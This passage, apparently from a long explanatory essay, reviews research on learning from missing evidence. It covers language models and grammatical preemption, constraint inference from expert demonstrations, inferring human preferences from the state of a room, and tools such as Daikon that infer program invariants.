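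The measure uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is higher for less expected words. For each verb, it is the average surprisal per word over five sentences in the unusual form minus the average for the usual form. With LLaMA-2 7B, the difference was 3.12 bits for "donate" and 0.21 for "give". People showed a similar contrast in an earlier collection of 50,000 forced choices, preferring the form with "to" 97% of the time for "donate" and 48% for "give".

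Across the 80 verbs like these, the correlation between the model's differences and the human choices was 0.52 for Pythia 160M, one of the smaller models, 0.79 for LLaMA-2 7B, and 0.83 for LLaMA-2 70B, the largest. A simple program that counted sequences of up to five words reached only 0.41, so the larger models had learned more than which words tend to appear next to each other.

People find both forms about equally acceptable with "cable" and "telegraph", but LLaMA-2 7B strongly favoured one. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the verbs being old-fashioned and appearing mainly in certain kinds of text. If so, the model mistook a peculiarity of the surviving texts for a restriction in the language, as a learner will when it doesn't know how its examples were selected.

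The correlation shows that models know which forms people prefer, but not what taught them. To find out, Guo and colleagues gave each verb a preemption score based on how often it occurs in its usual form (*c*) and its unusual form (*u*):

$$\text{score} = \frac{c + 1}{c + u + 2}$$

The measure of entrenchment was the verb's overall frequency. When each measure was controlled for the other, the preemption score had a correlation of 0.72 with the models' surprisal differences, compared with 0.24 for overall frequency. The corresponding correlations with human choices were 0.58 and 0.12.

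This is weaker evidence for preemption than it looks, because the score hardly depends on how often anyone has encountered the competing form. A verb with no unusual uses scores 0.990 if it has 100 usual ones and 0.9999 if it has 10,000. The score mostly measures how one-sided a verb's use is. A model that only reproduced the proportions in its training text would do well on it, and human choices should match it too, since the text records what people chose.

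The counts for causative verbs have a further problem. They compare transitive with intransitive uses and put sentences with "make" in a separate category, so the competitor of "she laughed him" is apparently "he laughed", which other researchers count as evidence for entrenchment only.

### Verbs with and without a competitor

Guo and colleagues also compared 20 verbs that have a competing form with 20 that have none, matched for overall frequency and four other properties. For LLaMA-2 7B, the unusual form had 2.36 bits more surprisal per word than the usual one when the verb had a competing form, and 0.91 bits more when it did not. In an eight-word sentence, this makes the unusual form nearly half a million times less probable than the usual one for verbs with a competing form, and about 155 times less probable for verbs without one.

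Guo and colleagues credit this design to "Winkler et al. (2015)", but the article under that name in their reference list is about attention and judgments of duration. The design comes from Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, the study of vanishing rabbits and swimming lifeguards. Guo and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.74 with ratings they attribute to Robenalt and Goldberg. They say that 108 people rated 24 causative verbs on a seven-point scale, but no data in the 2015 article match that description. Its first experiment had 108 raters but used 28 verbs and a five-point scale, and its second used a seven-point scale but had 40 verbs and 50 participants. The correlation should carry little weight until someone finds the source of the ratings.

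The original design also differs in ways that affect the conclusion. Robenalt and Goldberg decided which sentences had a competitor by asking other people to rephrase them. Eighteen out of twenty changed "The magician disappeared the rabbit" to "The magician made the rabbit disappear", while people reworded sentences like the one about the lifeguard in many different ways. Their key evidence was that participants preferred the rarer verb only where a competitor existed. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, which tested a single construction with sentences like "The lion roared the veterinarian out of the enclosure" (no competitor) and "The nurse bound cotton over the wound" (competitor).

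Robenalt and Goldberg warned against relying on the overall difference in ratings between sentences with and without a competitor. People tended to copy acceptable sentences unchanged, so these were more likely to be classed as having no competitor.

The 2026 study relies on this kind of overall difference but sorted its verbs differently. It counted a verb as having a competitor if one equivalent construction made up at least 60% of the verb's relevant uses, and as having none if no construction exceeded 45% or no clear equivalent existed. The two groups therefore differ largely in how much one construction dominates a verb's use. Because the groups match in frequency, the result is evidence against the idea that overall frequency explains everything, but it does not show that the models learned from the competing sentences in particular.

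### Fine-tuning and a flaw in the measure

To test whether frequency has a causal effect, Guo and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model extra training (fine-tuning) on 5,000 sentences. For ten verbs, one version of the sentences tripled the frequency of the usual form, a second made the two forms equally common, and a third tripled the frequency of the unusual form. The surprisal difference rose by 0.73 bits with the first version, and fell by 0.43 bits with the second and 0.29 bits with the third. It barely changed for ten control verbs.

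Guo and colleagues argue that a model sensitive only to frequency would have responded equally to tripling either form. But they concede that the original training text already favoured the usual form, so tripling that form reinforced an existing tendency, while tripling the other had to counteract it.

Wang and colleagues make a more basic objection. The measure is the surprisal of the bad sentence minus that of the good one, and the extra training consists of good sentences, so the difference can grow just because the good sentence has become more probable. The invented figures in this table give the surprisal of a whole sentence in bits.

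| | "Tommy laughed Mary" | "Tommy made Mary laugh" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| After extra training | 28 | 20 | 8 |

The surprisal of the error "laughed Mary" has fallen by two bits, so the error is now four times as probable as before. If "made Mary laugh" had taught the model that "laughed Mary" is wrong, the error should have become less probable. The difference has still risen by two bits, which on its own looks like preemption.

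The difference is still a reasonable measure of which form the model would choose. Suppose the model has to express that Tommy caused Mary to laugh and has only these two sentences to choose from. It would produce one error for every 64 good sentences before the extra training, and one for every 256 afterwards. But the difference can't show why the model would choose one form over the other, which is what the dispute between preemption and entrenchment is about.

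Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already avoids most of these errors. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning cannot show how the model first came to avoid them, and that changing the original training text would be a stronger test.

### Removing sentences before training

Controlled rearing provides that test. Researchers remove chosen sentences from a text, train a model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with a model that had different sentences removed. Wang and colleagues did this with 115-million-parameter models and 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They reduced every word to its dictionary form, so that "laughed" and "laughing" both counted as "laugh".

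The researchers studied the verbs "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb, they made one text without the causative paraphrases, such as "made me laugh", and another without an equal number of the verb's other uses, such as "I laughed". Both texts for "laugh" therefore lacked 99 of its uses, but only one still had the paraphrases. They trained five models on each text, 60 in all, to average out the effects of random starting points.

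Wang and colleagues first checked that models trained on the full text treated different verbs differently. These models preferred "Tommy make Mary laugh" to "Tommy laugh Mary", but had the opposite preference for verbs like "hit" and "push". "Break" and "roll" fell in between. In the main experiment, they measured only the average surprisal of errors like "Tommy laugh Mary", using 100 sentences per verb, so a change in the paraphrase with "make" could not affect the result.

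Preemption predicts that errors like "Tommy laugh Mary" will become more probable once the paraphrases are gone. For most of the verbs they became less probable. (One sentence in the results states the direction the other way round, but the summary, the discussion and the appendix all agree on this one.)

The paraphrases seem to have discouraged the error less than other uses of the verb did, or to have encouraged it. The result does not fit a simple version of entrenchment either, because if every use of a verb counted equally against the missing form, it should make no difference which 99 sentences were removed.

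The evidence for any one verb is thin, however. The corpus of about five million utterances contained only 15 paraphrases with "smile" and 31 with "sneeze". When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without reducing words to their dictionary forms, the effects for these two verbs changed direction and agreed with preemption. The finding that the models lack a clear preemption effect for single verbs is more secure than the finding that the effect is reversed.

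In another version, Wang and colleagues removed the paraphrases of all verbs at once, 7,452 sentences, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of other sentences at random. This time, removing the paraphrases tended to make the errors more probable, as preemption predicts, though the effect was generally weak. The models may therefore have learned something from the paraphrases of many verbs together that they did not learn from the paraphrases of a single verb.

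Such learning across verbs might help explain why people reject "The funny clown tammed Lisa" when they have only just encountered "tam", the invented verb for a kind of laughing. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the idea with an artificial language. Existing artificial-language experiments found preemption for single verbs after 64 sentences, but these models did not show preemption for single verbs.

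Wang and colleagues also applied the difference measure to their own models. By that measure, the paraphrases of "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to have a preemptive effect, even though keeping them had made the errors more probable in the same models. The results of the two 2026 studies therefore differ partly because the studies measured different things, not only because they used different models and texts.

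### Learning from what is present

Wang and colleagues think that "She made him laugh" makes "She laughed him" more probable because the models learn that the two constructions are similar, but not that they compete. Verbs like "boil" appear in both constructions in the text. A model that connects the constructions through these verbs may treat "made him laugh" as evidence that "laugh" can be transitive too. This is indirect positive evidence, where one form makes a different but related form more probable.

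The idea that models learn largely in this way comes from earlier controlled-rearing work, especially *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) by Kanishka Misra, one of the three researchers behind the new study, and Kyle Mahowald. Misra and Mahowald studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which use "a" even though the noun is plural. Models could learn that such phrases are acceptable without seeing any, partly from sentences like "six months is all I need", which also treat a plural length of time as a single thing. A learner that is good at filling gaps in its training text in this way, by generalizing from related sentences, risks also filling gaps that exist because the language forbids something.

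To look for preemption during training, Wang and colleagues saved their models just before and just after each batch of text that contained a paraphrase. If the paraphrase preempts the error, the surprisal of one should fall when the surprisal of the other rises. Instead, the two mostly rose and fell together. But a batch holds 8,192 words, nearly all of them unrelated to the paraphrase, and any of these could have shifted the surprisal of both sentences. Comparing batches with and without a paraphrase would show how much of the pattern the paraphrase caused.

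In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the paraphrases of 174 intransitive verbs but kept those of verbs like "boil", so the models could still connect the two constructions. If removing that connection had caused the earlier effect, the effect should have disappeared. It was almost as strong as before for most of the six verbs, though it reversed for "laugh". Paraphrases of similar verbs therefore seem to provide at least a small amount of real negative evidence.

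Both processes could also occur together. A learner must recognize that two constructions are similar before one can compete with the other, so learning the similarity could be an early stage of preemption. The models may lack information about the situation, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding the notes in some transcripts about what was going on around the child. An earlier neural network showed both preemption and entrenchment, but its designers had supplied the meanings by hand.

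Wang and colleagues studied one kind of error in one type of small model, and they say that larger models or other constructions might behave differently. They also treated every paraphrase as a missed chance to use the transitive, though some may not have been. Misra and Najoung Kim did find signs of preemption in models when they studied the double-object construction. The strength of the effect depended on features that influence whether the other word order would have been appropriate, such as whether the recipient was "me" or a longer phrase.

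### Passives that nobody says

Controlled rearing has also produced evidence about the passive. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". They accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", although most have probably never heard that sentence either. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, asked how a learner could tell the two kinds of passive apart.

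They had people rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100, and called the amount by which the passive scored lower the passive drop. It averaged about 9 points for ordinary action verbs like "push" and 62 for "last", "take" and "require" in sentences about duration. They then trained models of 117 million parameters on 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as an English speaker encounters by adolescence. Across these verbs, the models' passive drops correlated with the human ones at 0.91. On a larger, noisier set of ratings covering 475 verbs, the correlation was only 0.42.

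To test entrenchment, Leong and Linzen made the passive of "drop", an ordinary verb, as rare relative to its active as that of "last", a restricted one. "Drop" occurred 3,279 times in the active and 1,146 in the passive, while "last" occurred 723 times in the active and only four in the passive. They removed a few actives of "drop" and all but 18 of its passives, which gave it the same ratio as "last", and trained new models.

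They did this for 12 pairs of verbs. The passive drop of the altered verb grew in every pair, but it usually stayed well below that of the restricted verb. The one exception arose partly because the passive drop of the restricted verb, "resemble", fell unexpectedly. The same researchers had proposed this weaker version of entrenchment, in which a form becomes less acceptable as it becomes rarer relative to the alternative, in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023). The new experiment supports it as one influence among several.

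Meaning also seems to affect which passives the models accept. Passives tend to sound better when the action changes or moves something. Leong and Linzen took active sentences about dropping things and replaced the verb with "cost", "resemble" or "last", producing odd phrases like "lasted it into the water". This made the models somewhat more accepting of passives with "cost" and "resemble", even though the text contained no new passives. It had no consistent effect on "last", perhaps because the replacements made up less than a tenth of all uses of that verb.

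Removing passives of "drop" does not clearly test learning from absence, since it also removes positive evidence that the passive is allowed. A third experiment avoids this problem by adding an invented verb that appeared up to 2,000 times, always in the active. The more often the verb appeared, the larger its passive drop became, whether or not the sentences described something being changed. This looks like pure entrenchment, because the passive was always missing and only the number of active uses changed.

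But the passive drop is a difference between two forms, so Wang's objection applies here too. As the invented verb became more common, the test sentences containing it became more probable in both the active and the passive. More exposure to the new word may have led the models to assign it a higher probability in every position. The passive drop grew because the active gained more, but two thousand missing passives had not made the passive less probable than it was at the start.

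Comparing the verb with an equally familiar one that does occur in the passive would separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of the missing passive. Familiarity also complicated the human experiments.

### Gaps inside a prompt

The sentences discussed so far were missing from the training text. A model may also have to detect that something is missing from a document in its prompt. It isn't being trained then, so failed predictions do not change its weights. It has to use the text in the prompt to infer what is missing.

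*AbsenceBench* (2025), by Harvey Yiyun Fu, Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues, tests whether language models can notice missing text in a simple case. The model receives a document and a copy with some pieces deleted, and must list the deletions. The documents are number sequences, poems, and proposed code changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 score of 69.6% on inputs averaging about 5,000 tokens. F1 combines the share of deletions the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

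Models of that period did much better at the opposite task of finding an odd sentence inserted into a long text. Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model looks up relevant parts of its prompt. A model can attend to an inserted sentence, but a deletion leaves only the surrounding passages, now side by side. Scores improved when a placeholder marked each gap, which supports this explanation.

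Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so its score does not show what the models of late 2026 can do. An ordinary program can also find every deletion by comparing the two files line by line, so a model that can run one does not need to detect the gaps itself.

A model can find missing text by comparison only if it has the original. If it reads a hundred house plans without a steep staircase, it has no second set that includes one, so it would have to draw on its own knowledge of what architects could have drawn. *AbsenceBench* does not test that ability, because it always gives the model the complete document.

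## Algorithms that infer limits and preferences from what people never do

Constraint inference means estimating which actions or states are forbidden or impossible from the fact that a competent agent never takes those actions or enters those states. Roboticists who want a machine to learn unstated rules by watching people need some idea of what those people could have done instead. Some calculate what a person without the rules would have done.

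Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a general model of driving that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². One particular car never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. Scobee and Sastry count both limits as constraints. Their method could detect that something keeps the car below 100 km/h, but not whether the cause is a speed limit or the car's engine.

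### Ruling out the best route

The method needs a model of what the agent can do and a reward, which is a number for how well each course of action achieves the agent's goal. It also assumes that the agent usually prefers higher rewards but sometimes chooses worse options. The probability of a course of action ξ is then

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here *R* is the reward and β measures how closely the agent pursues it. *Z* is the sum of the numerator over everything the agent could do, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A constraint *C* removes some courses of action from the sum and so makes the remaining ones more probable. If *N* independent demonstrations *D* all respect the constraint, it makes them more likely by a factor of

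$$\frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D)} = \left(\frac{Z}{Z_C}\right)^N = \frac{1}{(1-q)^N}$$

where *q* is the probability that an unconstrained agent would have done something that *C* forbids. This is the earlier formula for the probability of an absence, turned upside down. For "laugh", the learner had to guess how often an allowed transitive would occur, whereas here the reward and the model supply the rate. The best single constraint is the one that rules out the most predicted behaviour without ruling out anything in the demonstrations.

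Suppose three routes to a goal have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and ten demonstrations include the second and third routes but never the best one. The table gives the probabilities for β = 1.

| Reward of route | Probability with no ban | Probability if the best route is banned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

*Z* is *e*³ + *e*² + *e*, or about 30.2, and falls to about 10.1 without the best route. The ratio is 2.99, so ten demonstrations are about 57,000 times more likely under a ban. If the missing route had a reward of 0, an unconstrained agent would take it only 9% of the time, and the data would be 2.6 times more likely under a ban. The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much the agent would have gained by taking the missing route.

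The factor also depends on the agent's competence, β. For the route worth 3, it rises to about 570 million when β = 2. When β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and the factor falls to 58 whatever the rewards are.

### How many constraints to add

Banning something that nobody did can only make the demonstrations more likely. A learner that looked for the most likely set of constraints would therefore ban everything it had not seen, which takes the size principle to its extreme. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit between predictions and demonstrations by less than a threshold. In the example, a ban improves the fit by the logarithm of *Z*/*Z_C*, which is 1.09 for the route worth 3 and 0.09 for a route worth 0. At the threshold of 0.1 used for their main results, the algorithm would ban the valuable route but not the worthless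 one.

This threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations. After a single trip along the route worth 2, the algorithm would ban both other routes, although the two bans together make that trip only four times more likely. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations.

In one simulation, a walker crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found several real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. A walker heading for the bottom right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was little evidence of a ban.

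Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first used recordings of people crossing the empty floor to estimate the reward, which favoured short paths. Then they divided the floor into one-foot squares and ran the algorithm on the walks around the obstacle. It correctly placed an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but ruling those out made paths through the rest unlikely. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold would have covered more of the obstacle but might also have produced more false marks.

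The recordings of the empty floor made this test easier than most real cases, because they showed how people walk when nothing is in the way. The method also can infer a constraint only if every demonstration satisfies it. If one volunteer had stepped over the obstacle, the algorithm could not have marked the squares under that path.

### Larger problems and uncertain outcomes

When outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent may avoid a dangerous state by luck or enter one by accident. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) therefore treat a constraint as a limit on the risk of entering a state at the next step. They set each limit as low as they can without excluding any risk the expert took in the demonstrations.

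McPherson and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated demonstrations in which each move had a one in ten chance of going in the wrong direction. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were correct. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while the algorithm missed real constraints outside that area. All the risk limits were fixed at 25%, so the test does not show whether the method can recover an expert's tolerance for risk.

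A robot with many continuously moving joints has too many possible states to list. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a neural network to estimate which combinations of state and action are allowed. The researchers first train a simulated agent to earn as much reward as it can under the network's current estimate. Then they adjust the network so that it rates the agent's behavior as less likely to be allowed and the expert's as more likely. They repeat both steps, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary constraints.

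Their illustration has two bridges, with the shorter route to the goal crossing the lower one. A lion sits on the lower bridge in the real world but not in the simulator. An agent trained only in the simulator takes the lower bridge and would be eaten. An agent that has seen the expert take the longer route can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, without knowing about the lion. The method does not require a model of how the environment works, but it does require the reward. The same was true of *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which trains a classifier to separate the states a learned agent visits from those the expert visits.

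### What careful behaviour leaves open

A driver who never hits a tree also never drives straight at one at full speed from five metres away, because a crash would then be inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an algorithm cannot use demonstrations by careful experts to distinguish the states in which the agent has failed from those in which it can no longer avoid failing.

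The proof compares an expert who avoids only the failures with one who avoids every state that leads inevitably to failure. The first expert must also avoid those states, since entering one would lead to a failure. The second also avoids all failures, because they belong to the larger set. The same behaviour is therefore best for both experts, so a learner cannot tell from any number of demonstrations which set the expert had in mind. Qadri and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, constraint inference recovers the larger set.

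The larger set depends on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. If neither can swerve, a learner that watches the car with weaker brakes will treat the 50 metres in front of the tree as forbidden at that speed, although the other car could safely drive through the first 25. Anwar and colleagues report that their constraints transferred to agents with different bodies, but Qadri and colleagues' result implies that such transfer can fail when the new agent has better or worse control than the expert did.

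Different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations even when the vehicle stays the same. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) points out that researchers usually look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely, but the search is too large to carry out exactly. It describes an approach that looks only for a policy, or way of behaving, that makes the demonstrations more likely, without trying to recover the constraints. This resembles moving from identifying a language to generating sentences in it.

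Identifiability is the question of whether any amount of data could single out one explanation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) answers it for rewards in a model of noisy agents like the one above. Even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour leaves two kinds of change to the reward undetectable. The first, potential shaping, changes rewards without affecting which choices are best, for example by adding reward for entering a room and subtracting the same amount for leaving. The second is any change to the reward for something that has no chance of happening when the agent behaves optimally.

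Nobody takes a banned route, so the records look the same whether it was worth 3 or 0. Behaviour alone therefore cannot reveal the route's value, which made the difference between a factor of 57,000 and one of 2.6. Methods for inferring constraints have to get that value from somewhere else.

### Learning without any violations

An expert who never breaks the rules provides only positive examples, like the adults in Baker's paradox. Recordings of less careful agents can supply the missing negative examples, but collecting them may be dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, instead generate these examples in simulation.

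Their method first learns from recordings of the expert how actions change the state of the world. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and simulates the next few steps. If a changed sequence would have earned more reward than the expert did, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid if the expert is perfect, the simulation is exact, and the method correctly accounts for rewards after the simulated steps. Under those conditions, no allowed sequence could earn more than the expert's, because a perfect expert chooses the best allowed sequence.

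The method also uses the expert's own path as evidence. If an expert stops at a certain line even though the reward would keep rising beyond it, there is probably a constraint at that line. When the researchers supplied the mathematical form of the constraint, the method needed only one demonstration to estimate a boundary at −2.98, close to the true value of −3. In another test with the same true value, the estimate was −2.05, an error Zhang and colleagues link to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

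In four simulated mazes, they compared the region each method marked as forbidden with the real one. The score was the area the two regions shared divided by the total area they covered together, so a perfect match would score 1. The new method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that had also received recordings of possible violations. However, for scoring, every method had to mark the 15% of positions it ranked as most likely to be forbidden, so the comparison tests whether a method can locate the forbidden region but not whether it can estimate the region's size.

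Agents trained with the learned constraints also violated the real ones less often, with 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier method across five simulated robots. These are good results for a method trained without examples of violations, but it was still given the reward. Its simulation also becomes less reliable for behavior further from the expert's. If the expert overlooked a better move, the method will wrongly infer that the move was forbidden.

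### The unbroken vase

Constraint inference starts from recordings of behaviour, but Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, asked what a robot could learn from seeing a room once. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so the robot can infer that she cares about it.

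The algorithm represents Alice's preferences as weights, θ, on features of the room such as the number of broken vases. For a given set of weights, it works out how she would probably have behaved. It then considers every history τ that could have ended in the present state, *s*₀, and adds up the probabilities:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to make the observed state more probable. Suppose half of the shortest paths across the room go over the vase. If Alice did not care about the vase, it would have a one in two chance of surviving one crossing and only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten. A weight against broken vases makes its survival much more probable.

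Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. In one, the robot walked around the vase. Another had a toy train that moved along a track and broke if anyone stepped on it. A simpler robot, designed to avoid all changes, broke the train at once to keep it in the same place. The new algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train intact but did not care where on the track it was.

The algorithm could also infer tasks. It inferred from two apples in a basket near some trees that Alice wanted apples picked, and the robot went on picking them without being told to. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and the toy train was running. Alice might have put the battery in the train either to run the train or to get rid of the battery, so the algorithm gave a positive weight to a running train and a negative weight to batteries. The robot then behaved correctly, although the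 inferred preferences were partly wrong.

The researchers had to tell the algorithm exactly how the world worked, which features might matter, and roughly how long Alice had been acting. When it assumed too short a time, it remained unsure what she wanted. When it assumed too long, it still learned what to avoid but underestimated her interest in apples, since someone who cared about them would have picked more than two in a hundred steps.

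The algorithm failed when the vase was far from Alice's path. She had no occasion to break it, so its survival was uninformative, and the robot walked over it. When the algorithm was not given Alice's starting position and treated every position as equally likely, the robot avoided the vase. It did so because the algorithm considered paths that Alice had not taken, although it had no better evidence about her.

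The approach also misses preferences that people did not have to act on. Shah and colleagues mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. A robot that infers preferences only from what people brought about would not learn that they want to keep the oxygen.

### A choice depends on the options

Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan generalized this kind of reasoning in 2020 under the name reward-rational choice. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice *c* from a set of options 𝒞, including demonstrations, corrections, switching a robot off, and leaving a room in a certain state. In simplified form, the probability of a choice is

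$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

If a person has only one option, they choose it with probability 1 whatever they want, so the choice is not evidence of their preferences. Someone who takes the stairs when the lift is out of order has not shown a preference for stairs, but a learner that treats the lift as working will infer one. Boyd and Goldberg's participants avoided a similar mistake with "ablim and proud of himself".

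Scobee and Sastry's formula has the same form. Constraint inference takes the reward as known and estimates which options were available, while preference inference takes the options as known and estimates the reward. If a learner knows neither, a missing route could mean either that the route was banned or that the agent strongly disliked it. In the example with three routes, lowering the first route's reward from 3 to −5 without a ban makes the ten demonstrations about 56,000 times more likely, while banning the route makes them about 57,000 times more likely. To tell a ban from a strong dislike, the learner would need cases in which the agent had far more to gain from taking the route, as with the steep stairs on ships.

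Language models bring much more background knowledge to such inferences than the algorithms above. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, tested whether models can use three demonstrations of a person's household habits to carry out a vague new instruction the way that person would. They scored each plan by the number of edits needed to correct it. In an updated version of the study, GPT-5.5 received exact logs of the person's actions. Its plans needed 6.1 edits on average when the preference was about how to handle things or where to put them. This fell to 2.4 when the model first stated the preference, and to 0.1 when the researchers told it the preference.

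Nearly all the difficulty in these tasks came from inferring the preference. For preferences about the order of tasks, GPT-5.5 still needed 9.8 edits when it was given the preference, so planning was also a problem. The demonstrations mostly show what the person does, so the study does not test how well models learn from what a person avoids.

### Separating wants from mistakes

All these methods assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's policy, π, is then

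$$\pi = p(R)$$

They assume the learner knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in every possible situation. The learner must work out *p* and *R*. The table gives four explanations of why Alice always walks around the vase.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| An unbroken vase | She picks good ways to get what she wants |
| A broken vase | She picks good ways to get the opposite of what she wants |
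| Nothing | She walks around the vase whatever she wants |
| To perform exactly the actions she does perform | She picks the action that satisfies this most at each moment |

All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observations cannot tell them apart. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one between a ban and a dislike, which a learner can reduce by watching people when the stakes are higher.

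Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that produces an explanation's planner and reward can also produce the policy with a few more lines that run the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But it also takes only a few more lines to turn the policy into the explanation in which Alice wants nothing, so that explanation is about as simple as any can be.

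A programmer can also take the correct explanation of Alice's behavior, put a minus sign in front of the reward, and have the planner reverse the sign again before using it. The result is almost as short as the original, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what Alice wants from its exact opposite.

These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational. The result about reversed wants does not depend on this conjecture.

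Daniel Kokotajlo objected in 2019 that the argument proves too much, because a similar one would show that simplicity cannot help physicists find the laws of nature. A follow-up to the original paper, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains that no data can change the relative odds of two physical theories that make identical predictions, but that this doesn't matter in practice because either theory can be used. It does matter for preferences, because a robot could predict Alice's behaviour equally well whether it thought she wanted the vase intact or broken, but if it tried to help her, it would protect the vase in one case and smash it in the other.

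Another reply is that the shortest description of human behaviour might consist of wants and a way of pursuing them. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the odd ones, contrary to the conjecture. This would make it a serious candidate, but preferring simplicity would still give no reason to choose it over its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning preferences. People often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation and that go beyond favoring simple explanations. The paper calls these normative assumptions and suggests building some of them into machines. It describes an early attempt in which a learner first assumes that people are roughly rational, then adjusts its model of their planning to account for their systematic errors.

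Asking Alice what she wants does not avoid the problem by itself, because her answer is one more action that the planner could have produced for any reason. Her answer becomes evidence of what she wants once the learner assumes that she usually tells the truth about it.

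## What gaps in technical records have revealed

Programmers, chemists and at least one physicist have learned something from what was missing from technical records. The gaps were due to physics, habit or deliberate choice. In every case, the people or programs that drew the inference relied on some knowledge from outside the record.

### Values that a program never takes

Programmers rarely write down all the rules their programs rely on, such as that a number is never zero because a later line divides by it. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that looks for these rules. Daikon runs a program on many inputs and records the values of its variables. It starts with a fixed list of possible rules, such as "x is never zero" or "x is always less than y", and drops a rule as soon as a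 recorded value breaks it.

Some of the surviving rules will be coincidences, so Daikon calculates how likely each gap was to arise by chance. Suppose a variable ranges over *r* whole numbers that include zero, all equally likely. The probability that zero never appears in *s* observations is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)^s$$

This is the earlier formula for the probability of an absence, with 1/*r* as the rate. If the variable ranges over 200 numbers, the probability of seeing no zero in a hundred observations is 0.61, so Daikon would report nothing. After a thousand observations the probability is 0.007, below the article's 1% threshold. Ernst and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold for real use, because the tool may test millions of possible rules, and at 1%, a million tests could produce ten thousand coincidences. Real variables also rarely take all their values equally often,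 so the calculation is only a rough guide to which gaps deserve attention.

One test of Daikon used a textbook program that adds up a list of numbers. The researchers ran the program on 100 random lists, each 7 to 13 numbers long. Daikon found the rules stated in the textbook and a crucial one missing from it, that the variable N equals the length of the list. But it also reported that N always lies between 7 and 13. This rule came from the researchers' choice of lists, and it disappeared when they used lists with more varied lengths.

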